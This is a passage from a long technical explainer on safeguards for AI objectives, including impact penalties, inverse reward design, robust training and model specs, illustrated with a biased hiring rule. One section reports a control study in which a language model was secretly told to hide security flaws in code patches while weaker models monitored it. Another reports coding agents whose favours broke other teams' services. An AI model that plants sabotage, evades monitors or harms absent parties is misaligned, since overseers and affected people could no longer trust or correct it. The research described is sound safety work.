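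These results show that the method can work beyond tiny grids, but it left between a quarter and three quarters of the damage in place. Turner and colleagues tested the agents mainly on levels from their training. Unlike in the earlier experiments, four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than one, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Setting the weight

The agent breaks the vase if the weight is too small and does nothing if it is too large. In the SafeLife experiments, agents stopped moving at high weights. In the earlier grids, an agent with a weight above 1 never entered the goal square, because that ended the episode and removed every chance of achieving an auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was then equal to the scale, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, which is negative when the weight λ is above 1.

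The vase example shows which values of the weight λ work. Suppose the detour also disturbs the auxiliary goal by 0.1, because crossing the room takes time. The detour is then worth 0.95 − 0.1λ and the direct route 1.00 − 0.9λ. The robot takes the detour when λ is between 0.0625 and 9.5. Below that range it takes the direct route, and above it the robot stands still.

A designer who doesn't know these numbers can start with a high weight and lower it until the robot begins to do its job. Turner and colleagues suggested this in 2019, and Krakovna and colleagues did much the same in 2020, choosing the highest weight at which the agent could still complete its task. In the example, the robot would start moving when the weight dropped just below 9.5, and it would take the detour. This procedure needs no measure of side effects, unlike a search based on hidden performance scores.

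Such a safeguard works only if the auxiliary goals are sensitive to the damage. If breaking the vase reduced the auxiliary value by 0.105 instead of 0.9, the robot would prefer the detour to the direct route only when the weight λ was above 10. At those weights it would prefer to stand still, so no weight would make it take the detour. If the designer lowered the weight until the robot moved, it would break the vase, and the designer would find out only by checking the vase.

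A designer can also stop lowering the weight too early or lower it too far. If a cautious robot seems good enough, the designer may miss much of its usefulness, as with the recommender that stays at 16. Competition gives designers a reason to keep lowering the weight, and Turner and colleagues warn that developers may cut corners on safety where the penalty reduces performance.

### Adjusting the weight during use

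In May 2026 Overman and Bayati, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed adjusting the weight automatically while the system is working. They kept the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaced the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score. If qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

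Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + … + |qₙ(a) − qₙ(a₀)|

The system chooses the action with the highest value of

usefulness of a − λ × Δ(a)

After each decision, it learns whether it committed a violation and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (violation − α)

Here violation is 1 or 0 in the simplest case, α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets how fast the weight changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a safe decision lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe decisions cancel one violation.

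Overman and Bayati prove that after T decisions the average violation rate is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1)/T

where λ_safe is a weight large enough to make the system always choose the default. If λ_safe is 3 and the weight starts at 0, the second term is 11/T. The guarantee is then weak after 100 decisions, when it allows a rate of 16 per cent, but after 1,100 it allows only 6 per cent. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. It does assume that the default action never causes a violation, that the overseers always score other actions differently from the default, and that the system sees every violation straight away. Noisy or delayed reports weaken the bound without destroying it.

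The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the one written with the least effort was the default. Half the time, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each seeing the patch and four random files.

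| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets, but the gain in usefulness was small. With a 5 per cent target, the system solved seven more problems than the default did and released 15 flawed patches. A designer could do almost as well without overseers by picking the thorough patch at random for 9 per cent of problems and the default for the rest. That would also give a flaw rate of about 5 per cent and would solve about 13.5 per cent of problems. But the automatic method doesn't require anyone to know the rate of sabotage beforehand. In one test, the researchers raised that rate from 20 to 80 per cent partway through, and the share of flawed patches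 stayed within about two percentage points of the target.

A second test used text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or harm people to get ahead. Over ten runs of one game, an unconstrained Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent and scored 54.0. With a target rate of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the score was 55.5, a difference well within the variation between runs. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent and the score fell to 39.5.

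The update rule lowers the weight after every safe decision, so the system becomes steadily less cautious until a violation occurs. This is tolerable for small, frequent harms, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, where even the first violation could do severe harm.

The method also needs more specification than the earlier penalties did. In the software test, the overseers were told only to flag anything suspicious, but in the games each overseer watched for a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty. In both tests, the researchers had to define a violation before the weight could respond to one. If the system causes harm outside that definition, the update treats the decision as safe and lowers the weight.

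## Would a general safeguard notice unfair treatment?

A robot that breaks a vase changes the room and loses options it had before. A hiring model that follows rule M instead of rule F does neither in any obvious way, since a rejected applicant's situation stays the same and the model can still accept anyone later. A penalty on lost options, such as relative reachability or attainable utility preservation, would therefore be about the same for both rules, and training would still select M because it makes 75 mistakes per 1,000 applicants while F makes 80. Researchers designed these penalties for moving agents, so applying them to hiring is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a safeguard against unfairness has to measure what happens to people.

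### Protecting the status quo

A designer could penalise changes in who gets what from the existing distribution. Amodei and colleagues argue against side effects on the grounds that a random change to a status quo reflecting people's preferences will probably make it worse. That argument would seem to support such a penalty.

That argument is plausible for a furnished room, where somebody chose to put the vase on the table. It is less plausible for jobs or medical care, whose distribution reflects the preferences of people with the power to hire and treat, and perhaps nobody else's. The argument also concerns random changes, whereas correcting a biased rule is a deliberate change. Amodei and colleagues do not apply their argument to unfair distributions, so the consequences that follow are inferred from it.

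Suppose an employer's managers already make the same decisions as rule M, and a designer penalises the model for every decision that differs from theirs. Switching to F changes at least 49 decisions per 1,000, because F makes 27 more mistakes on the majority and 22 fewer on the minority. If each changed decision costs as much as w mistakes, the totals are

- M: 75
- F: 80 + 49w

The penalty counts against the fairer rule at every weight. If the managers' decisions had matched F instead, the total loss would be 75 + 49w for M and 80 for F, and training would keep F if w were above 5/49, about 0.10. Such a penalty can stop a new model from making fair decisions less fair, but it also makes unfair decisions harder to correct.

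The health care algorithm shows how large the problem could be. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting its bias would more than double the share of Black patients receiving extra help. A side-effect penalty measured against the existing allocation would apply to that whole improvement.

An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline might even interfere with other people's reforms, just as it took the sushi off the belt. If a hospital opened a clinic for patients who had lacked access to care, the agent could reduce its penalty by undoing the clinic's effect on their access.

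The designer could choose a fairer baseline, such as allocation by measured illness. But anyone who can describe that baseline already knows what fairness requires in this case and could write it down as a constraint.

### Other people's options

Amodei and colleagues regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the harms that an action imposes on others. They point out that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) builds on this point with an agent that considers how much reward others can expect after it has finished, instead of what it could still achieve itself.

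A value function V gives the total reward that someone can expect from a given state onwards. The agent starts with a list of possible value functions and a probability P for each. While it works, it earns its usual reward multiplied by a weight α₁. When it stops in a final state s′, it also receives (leaving out any discount for delay)

α₂ × [P(V₁) × V₁(s′) + P(V₂) × V₂(s′) + …]

The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. The agent ignores everyone else when α₂ is 0 and ignores its own reward when α₁ is 0. A value function can stand for one person, a guess about what that person wants, or the combined interests of several people, so the designer doesn't have to specify how many people there are.

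Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe variants of the final payment:

- The agent receives the lowest of the possible values instead of the average, which guards against rare disasters.
- Each value counts only up to its level at the start, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for helping them.
- Each person has a separate weight.
- The payment depends only on whoever would be worst off.

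A test of the idea used a grid world where two agents each had to build a box. Both needed the only key to the factory, and each agent lost 1 point for every step it took. In one experiment, the agents worked at the same time. The first learned with α₁ = 1 while the second followed a fixed routine.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
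| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not finish. By returning the key, the first agent lost 1 point and saved the second 90, so a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make it do so. Above a weight of 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which moved 8 points from the first agent to the second without changing their total.

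In another of their examples, several agents want to play with a doll. An agent that maximises the average value leaves the doll close to most of the others, while one that considers the worst case puts it where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. An agent that only avoids making anyone worse off leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm one of the others. That variant protects an advantage that one agent happened to have at the start, so the status quo objection applies to it too.

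Separate weights can also shift losses from one person to another. In a third example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An agent that gives the owner a weight of 1 walks around the garden. If the weight is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

Whether this approach would favour rule F depends on what the value functions represent. The table shows the approach applied to the two rules, with each mistake counted as an equal loss to the person misjudged.

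| Each value function stands for | The agent considers | Loss under M | Loss under F | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant | The average | 7.5% | 8% | M |
| One applicant | The worst-off | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| One group | The average, with equal weights | 17.5% | 8% | F |
| One group | The worst-off | 30% | 8% | F |

Averaging over applicants reproduces the original objective. Looking only at the worst-off applicant doesn't help either, because both rules misjudge someone. The agent prefers F only when the designer divides the applicants into groups and gives the minority more weight than its share of the applicants.

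Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to obtain realistic value functions. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, which makes the weights hard to set. They warn that the same weights could be used to treat people unfairly or to harm them on purpose.

### Harm to absent teams

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty for harm to others on language models. Two agents had separate programming tasks in a shared code repository. One agent needed a change to a file the other owned, and the owner could make the change as a favour. The obvious change would break a service belonging to a team with no agent present, but a more careful change would not. Like rejected applicants, absent teams bear the result of a decision without taking part in it.

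The agents, which ran on GPT-6 Luna, completed favours in 77.5 per cent of 200 tasks when there was no penalty, and 43.9 per cent of those favours harmed an absent team. The researchers then deducted 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team and told the agents what they had lost. The share of favours that caused harm fell to 24.1 per cent. The agents also completed favours in fewer tasks, 70.5 per cent, and those that needed help succeeded less often.

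Those percentages work out as follows:

| | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. Harmless favours rose by 20, and the total number of favours fell by 14. In some of the tasks that Choudhury and colleagues examined closely, agents found a safer way to help, such as creating a separate limit for one service instead of raising the limit for all of them. In others they stopped helping, and in one of these the original favour had been harmless.

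This penalty covered any change that broke a test, so nobody had to list the dangerous ones. But the researchers had already decided whose interests counted, and each absent team's tests defined what would harm that team. An employer has no ready-made test that fails when its model wrongly rejects a good applicant.

### A floor under everyone's welfare

A designer who knows what each person wants can limit the harm to each of them directly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from the fact that a model serving people who disagree can please some of them only at others' expense. They represent a person's preferences as a weight on each feature of a possible response. They then summarise everything the model does as a list of numbers, one per feature, which they call its impact. A person's welfare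 is

(weight on feature 1 × impact on feature 1) + (weight on feature 2 × impact on feature 2) + …

The designer can then maximise total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a chosen floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted total in which anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor gets extra weight. The extra weight can be small. In the two-rules example, training switches from M to F when the minority's share of the weight rises from 10 per cent to just over 12 per cent.

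Welfare is zero on this scale when the model picks between two responses at random. A floor of zero therefore guarantees that nobody does worse than under random choice. Unlike an impact penalty, it gives no special protection to the existing distribution.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. They also tried three methods without floors. One maximised total welfare, another pooled everyone's comparisons as standard training on human feedback does, and a third ensured nobody could gain by misreporting their preferences. All three left some people worse off than random choice would have. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

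Floors for individuals remove the need to name groups, but the designer has to estimate every person's preferences, and the guarantee fails if the chosen features leave out something people care about. Individual floors also suit a model that gives each person many responses better than one that makes a single decision about each. For example, no imperfect hiring rule can guarantee every applicant a correct decision. Wojtowicz and colleagues also allow floors for groups, but then the designer must again choose the groups. They leave open who should set the weights and floors.

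### Training for the worst-off share

Fairness researchers have developed a general safeguard that requires neither group labels nor stated preferences. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied services such as speech recognition, whose operators often don't know which users belong to a minority, in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. If the service works badly for some users, they leave, and the next version learns from even fewer people like them.

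The simplest form of the safeguard ranks everyone by their loss and minimises the average loss of the worst-off 10 per cent. No other tenth of the population can have a higher average, so if this average is low, it is also low for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups that nobody has thought of. The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. The average loss of a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population could be up to twice that of the worst-off 10 per cent.

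Hashimoto and colleagues use a more flexible version. They consider every way of reweighting the data within a certain distance of the original, and minimise the loss under the worst of these. The designer sets the distance from a lower bound α on the smallest group's share of the population:

distance = (1/α − 1)²

In practice, training ignores examples whose loss is below some threshold and gives the others more influence the further they exceed it.

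In a simulation, each of two groups gained 1,000 new users every round and lost users in proportion to the mistakes the model made on them. An ordinary model was about equally accurate for both groups at first, but in most runs one group shrank and the model's accuracy for that group fell sharply after about 300 rounds. With worst-case training, accuracy stayed near 80 per cent.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested systems that suggested the next word as people typed tweets in African-American English or Standard American English. They collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate how the user base would change. For African-American English, the minority dialect, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Results for Standard American English fell slightly. Participants copied tweets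 assigned to them, so they did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed.

### Why it still picks rule M

In the hiring example, a decision is either right or wrong, so each applicant's loss is 0 or 1. The worst-off 10 per cent are 100 of the 1,000 applicants. Under M, they include all 75 people it misjudges, so their error rate is 75 per cent. Under F, they include all 80 people it misjudges, so their error rate is 80 per cent. Training for the worst-off share therefore selects M, as ordinary training does. Comparing named groups favours F instead, because the worst-off group's error rate is 30 per cent under M and 8 per cent under F.

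The score is the total number of mistakes divided by 100, whether the people misjudged are spread across the population or concentrated in the minority. The more flexible version does no better, because with α at 10 per cent it allows such heavy reweighting that both rules score 100 per cent. That gives no basis for choosing F in training.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this problem is general. When each loss is 0 or 1, ranking any two models by their worst-case loss over a broad family of reweightings gives the same order as ranking them by average loss, if the better model's worst-case loss is below 100 per cent. The two rules' scores of 75 and 80 per cent fit this pattern.

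Designers usually train with a smoother loss that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues show that worst-case training then amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. This can produce a different model, but not reliably a fairer one. It also makes the model more sensitive to outliers, such as examples with the wrong label. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that false data planted by an adversary can look like data from a badly served minority.

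### When the loss is graded

The result changes if each person's loss can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose M and F are speech recognisers, and a user's loss is the share of her words they get wrong. M gets 5 per cent of words wrong for every majority user and 30 per cent for every minority user, while F gets 8 per cent wrong for everyone. The average losses are still 7.5 and 8 per cent. But the worst-off tenth under M is now exactly the minority, with a loss of 30 per cent, compared with 8 per cent under F, so worst-case training selects F without using group labels.

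Hashimoto and colleagues note that the method therefore works best when losses differ much more between groups than within them. They consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, partly because the worst-off people it finds may not match the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

For yes-or-no decisions, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is to have users sort the training data into groups and to reweight only whole groups. Under moderate reweighting, with a strength δ, a model's score is

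overall error + √δ × spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size. For M the spread is 7.5 points, and for F it is 0. With δ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, M scores 12.8 and F scores 8, so training picks F. It would do so for any δ above about 0.004.

One of their tests used a standard data set on incomes, with people grouped by high or low income. Ordinary training had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, which rose to 30.4 per cent under the worst reweighting of the groups. Worst-case training without groups did no better, with 15.4 and 30.4 per cent. Training with the groups supplied cut the worst-case error to 19.1 per cent but raised the overall error to 18.7 per cent.

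### Information a safeguard needs

When each person gets a single yes-or-no decision, the designers of a safeguard have to specify which people to compare. If the loss is graded, so that it measures the size of each error, a safeguard can work with less information. Suppose an employer doesn't record which applicants care for a sick relative, and a timed test greatly underestimates carers' abilities. The employer couldn't write a constraint for carers, but training to reduce the largest errors in estimated ability could still protect them if they made up at least a tenth of applicants.

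A general safeguard would need an accurate measure of ability to detect unfair treatment. If managers underrate carers and the model predicts the managers' ratings perfectly, the loss is zero for everyone, including the worst-off tenth. Identifying which people are carers would not reveal the problem either, just as comparing prediction errors by race would not have exposed the bias in the health care algorithm.

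## Can a system learn constraints that nobody wrote down?

A mover who is paid by the box will still walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with implied terms, which are unwritten obligations that law and custom add to a contract. If she breaks the vase, the customer might deduct the cost from her pay or fire her, her reputation might suffer, and she might feel guilty or incompetent. She can predict this without having discussed vases. Both sides can also predict the limits of her obligations. She has to take reasonable care, but she doesn't have to finish the job if the customer locks her out.

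Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need norms like these, which come from outside the reward function a designer writes for a particular task. They support this by analogy with contracts, not with a proof or an experiment.

They consider writing one community's norms into the system as impossible as writing a complete contract. Norms vary between communities and depend on the situation. Breaking the vase may be fine if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need. But even then it may be wrong if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make recovery less likely. The system would instead have to learn to predict how the people around it will judge an action, and count a loss for actions those people would condemn. Children develop a similar ability early, and by about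 age three they understand that a rule can apply in one context but not in another.

Predicting norms differs from learning preferences because a preference belongs to one person, while a norm belongs to a group. A manager may prefer to hire men and still know that a court would condemn him for it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the system to predict a community's reactions "whatever its content". In a town that shuns employers who hire from a minority, a system that predicted the neighbours' reactions accurately would learn to discriminate. Implied terms come from both law and custom, so somebody would have to decide which prevails if discrimination law forbade what local custom required.

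Nobody has yet built a system that infers norms as well as the mover does. Researchers have mostly worked with narrower evidence of what people want, such as the reward a designer wrote, the corrections people make later, or their choices between two answers.

### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. The reward probably works well in the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it.

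In their model, the reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows Alice's stated reward in the training world. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true weights, w. The probability of each possible w, given the reward she wrote, is then proportional to

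P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the designer's reward. w·φ̃ is how good the resulting behaviour is if w is the true reward. β is how skilled the robot assumes the designer is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

Suppose the training world has a four-step route over grass and a six-step route over dirt, and each step costs 1. Alice either minds the grass, which then costs another 5, or doesn't mind it. She can write a reward that penalises grass, which sends the robot over dirt, or one that ignores grass. With β = 1:

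- If she minds grass, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the grass route −9, so she writes the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95 per cent.
- If she doesn't, the routes are worth −6 and −4, so she writes the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12 per cent.

If the two cases were equally likely at first, seeing the penalty raises the probability that she minds grass to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.12), about 89 per cent.

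The robot is as uncertain about lava after seeing her reward as it was before, because the training world contained no lava. The lava count is zero whatever reward she writes, so the weight on lava drops out of the calculation.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to choose a path without knowing what the lava is worth. Suppose, as in the vase example, that the path through one square of lava earns 45 points and the detour earns 43, before counting the lava itself. The lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The lava path still earns 45 on average, so a robot that plans by the average drives through the lava.

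Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible true rewards and choose the path with the best worst-case value across the sample. The lava path could be worth as little as 35, while the detour is always worth 43, so the robot takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible true rewards.

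Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary and only differences between rewards matter. A robot that compares every path with staying put tends to stay put when it knows little, while one that compares them with its behaviour in training falls back on that behaviour. The training comparison worked best in the researchers' tests, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps. Designers who use an impact penalty face much the same problem when they choose a baseline.

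The tests used grid maps with no lava in training and about 5 per cent lava afterwards. When the robot had a label for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided lava. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numbers for each square, with no label for lava. The designer had fitted the reward to examples of grass, dirt and target squares. The robot avoided lava about as well as before. It did worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted every square into one of the familiar types, because the program can classify lava as the target.

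The robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. The true reward also has to be among those the robot considers, and in these experiments it considered only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops that restriction and requires only that the system can estimate probabilities over the possible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key, because the robot could then find out whether it had met lava or gold.

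### When an omission looks deliberate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied navigation, but the same calculation works for the two hiring rules. Suppose an employer can write an objective that counts only mistakes, which produces rule M, or one that also penalises the group gap, which produces rule F. The employer either doesn't care about the gap or would accept 0.1 points of extra error to remove one point of it. For an employer who cares, the total penalty is 7.5 + 25 × 0.1 = 10 for M and 8 for F. The system initially assigns equal probability to both kinds of employer, then is given the objective that counts only mistakes.

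The probability that the employer cares about fairness falls from 50 to 16 per cent with β = 1, and to about 1 in 20,000 with β = 5. The more competent the system assumes the employer to be, the more confidently it concludes that the employer left fairness out on purpose. At 16 per cent, worst-case planning would probably still choose F, because most samples would include a caring employer, but at 1 in 20,000 hardly any would.

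The result changes if the training data included no minority applicants. Both objectives would then lead to the same behaviour in training, so the system could learn nothing from the omission, as in the lava example. A cautious system that later encountered minority applicants, and knew both rules' error rates, would choose F. Inverse reward design is therefore most useful for situations that were absent when the designer wrote the objective. It can't distinguish an employer who overlooked a gap in the data from one who noticed it and didn't mind.

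### Correcting the objective repeatedly

People can also change the objective after seeing what the system does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model of a robot with an incomplete proxy. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world, then keeps the proxy, replaces it, or switches the robot off.

Their Proposition 3 shows that this alone does not guarantee any gain in utility. A robot could raise advertising revenue by a tiny amount ε while lowering content diversity by 1/ε. The proxy would improve, but utility could collapse before anyone reacted. With the worst possible robot, the best outcome a person can guarantee is no change in utility, by switching it off immediately.

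They therefore assume an efficient robot, one that lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in its proxy. They also assume diminishing returns and smooth trade-offs. Theorem 3 then tells the person which attributes to include. These are the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility gained per unit of resources, and each must be strictly more sensitive than every attribute left out. The proxy is

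U(chosen attributes, all other attributes at their current values)

The theorem states that, within some region around the current state, any change by an efficient robot that raises this proxy also raises true utility. Such a change moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more.

In the four-attribute example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at the start, so they belong in the proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four are equally sensitive, so the theorem no longer applies and the person should switch the system off.

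Proposition 4 extends the guarantee to a series of corrections. If the person puts the most sensitive attributes in the proxy at every check, utility keeps rising, provided that the robot can't leave the safe region before the next check. Suppose a check takes place at (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83), where utility is 19.7, and the person correctly leaves the proxy unchanged. If the robot reaches (7, 7, 1, 1) before the next check, utility will have fallen to 16, so a faster optimiser needs more frequent checks.

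Under Proposition 5, described earlier, correction leads to the best possible state if the robot also keeps every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. In the example, trading revenue against diversity raises utility from 16 to 18. Engagement is then the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least, so the person puts those two in the next proxy, and trading one against the other raises utility to 20.

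The person in the model sees the whole state and knows every sensitivity, but the designers of a real recommender would struggle to measure well-being at every check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave human error and disagreement between people to later work. They also note that the robot must not interfere when people change its proxy.

Correction also comes after the harm. An employer could start with rule M, compare the groups' error rates after 1,000 applicants and switch to F. By then, M would have made 22 more mistakes on minority applicants than F would have, and switching would not help the people affected.

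### Learning from comparisons

Large language models, which generate text, need an objective for answers to almost any request, and nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good. Developers therefore use preference training, which in its basic form has four steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person, called a rater, chooses the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices.
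4. The language model trains by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly.

The usual formula for the third step comes from work on paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r is the score, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater chooses A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point and 88 per cent if A leads by two. The loss for each comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. With a two-point lead for A, the loss is 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

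In this way, raters can convey constraints that nobody has listed. If they keep rejecting insulting answers, the reward model learns to give insults low scores, possibly even insults that no rater has seen. But the score is a proxy for what people want, and the objective behind it is again an average.

### Written principles

Developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave. They can use such a document to instruct raters, or have a model judge which of two answers follows it better. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example that resembles the mover's contract. A user asks an assistant to clean up a computer desktop, and the assistant deletes all the files, although keeping them was an implied term of the request.

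OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the Model Spec separates fixed rules from matters of judgement. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, for example on helping to cause catastrophes or direct physical harm. The rest of the guidance consists of defaults. Some, such as truthfulness, can be overridden only by an explicit instruction, while defaults about style can also change with the context. To limit side effects, the model should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the task and avoid bad surprises, and weigh these aims against finishing the task quickly and well. This is much like an impact penalty, but with judgement in place of a numerical weight.

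OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, it is now based on faithfulness to what people intend and value rather than literal obedience. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added principles on following relevant social norms, which brings the document closer to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed. In one of the document's examples, a model helping someone compare job offers may consider their earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, as long as it makes that assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

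The same revision made the control of side effects a user-level principle. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this change because users can explicitly override such principles. People outside the conversation, who may suffer the side effects, have no say in that decision. The hard rules still apply, but they are meant for harms more serious than a broken vase.

thezvi contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution with OpenAI's rules of action. An outsider can check a rule more easily, but good character, if training can produce it, might extend to cases that no rule covers. OpenAI argues that even a very capable model couldn't replace written rules, because intelligence doesn't determine which values should take priority. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no specific boundaries to debate. OpenAI also accepts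 that explicit rules won't capture everything, and that trust will increasingly depend on skills such as reasoning well about human values.

OpenAI writes that a public framework matters for fairness because it helps people see why a model treats them as it does and "identify, question, and address fairness concerns when they arise". This supports a right to challenge a decision, which is different from a limit on the gap between groups. An earlier version already had a fairness rule, and thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that its wording changed from encouraging fairness to upholding it. But a model that upholds fairness still has to choose between, say, calibration and equal error rates when it can't satisfy both.

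A model may also fail to follow a written principle. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the document, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

### Raters with the same bias

If a system learns its constraints from people, it can learn their prejudices too. Collecting more opinions reduces only the mistakes that differ from person to person. Suppose 100 raters score job applicants, each with an independent error of about 10 points, and all of them rate women 5 points too low. Averaging their scores shrinks the independent error to about 1 point, but the 5-point bias remains. Inverse reward design has a similar weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their simple model of designers' errors leaves out systematic bias.

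Written principles offer a partial remedy. A rater who underrates women without noticing may still agree that sex shouldn't affect the score, and a company can then check the ratings against that principle. This works for biases that people reject once they're stated, but does little about a bias that the people writing the principles share with the raters. OpenAI says that dozens of its staff have contributed text to its principles and that public feedback has led to many changes. Publishing the principles at least lets outsiders object to a sentence, which they can't do with the internal numbers of a reward model.

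### Outvoted minorities

Averaging can also override a minority when nobody is prejudiced. Suppose 90 per cent of raters belong to a majority and 10 per cent to a minority. Answer X suits the majority slightly better, so 60 per cent of them choose it over answer Y. Every minority rater chooses Y because X offends them. X wins 0.9 × 60 = 54 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores X higher than Y by ln(54/46), or about 0.16, and a language model that maximises the score will give everyone X. The comparisons record which answer people chose, but not that the choice mattered far more to the minority.

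Pooling real people's comparisons caused the same problem in the tests by Wojtowicz and colleagues described earlier, leaving some of those people worse off. A designer could respond by setting floors on individual welfare or by giving minority raters more weight. In this example, Y wins once the minority has more than one sixth of the total weight. But then the designer has to decide which groups count as minorities and how much weight each deserves.

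Another reply is that the model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If it predicts that one answer would offend a user, it can give that user another. This solves much of the problem when people disagree about tone or advice, but it doesn't help with a decision that affects many people at once, such as which rule an employer should use for all applicants.

### Harm that nobody sees

People can correct only what they notice. Suppose a language model advises job applicants on what salary to ask for, and suggests $100,000 to a man and $95,000 to an equally qualified woman. A rater who compares two answers to the woman's request sees two reasonable figures and has no reason to object. The gap appears only if someone submits the same request twice, changing only the applicant's sex. A developer can add such pairs to the training data, but must first list the attributes to vary.

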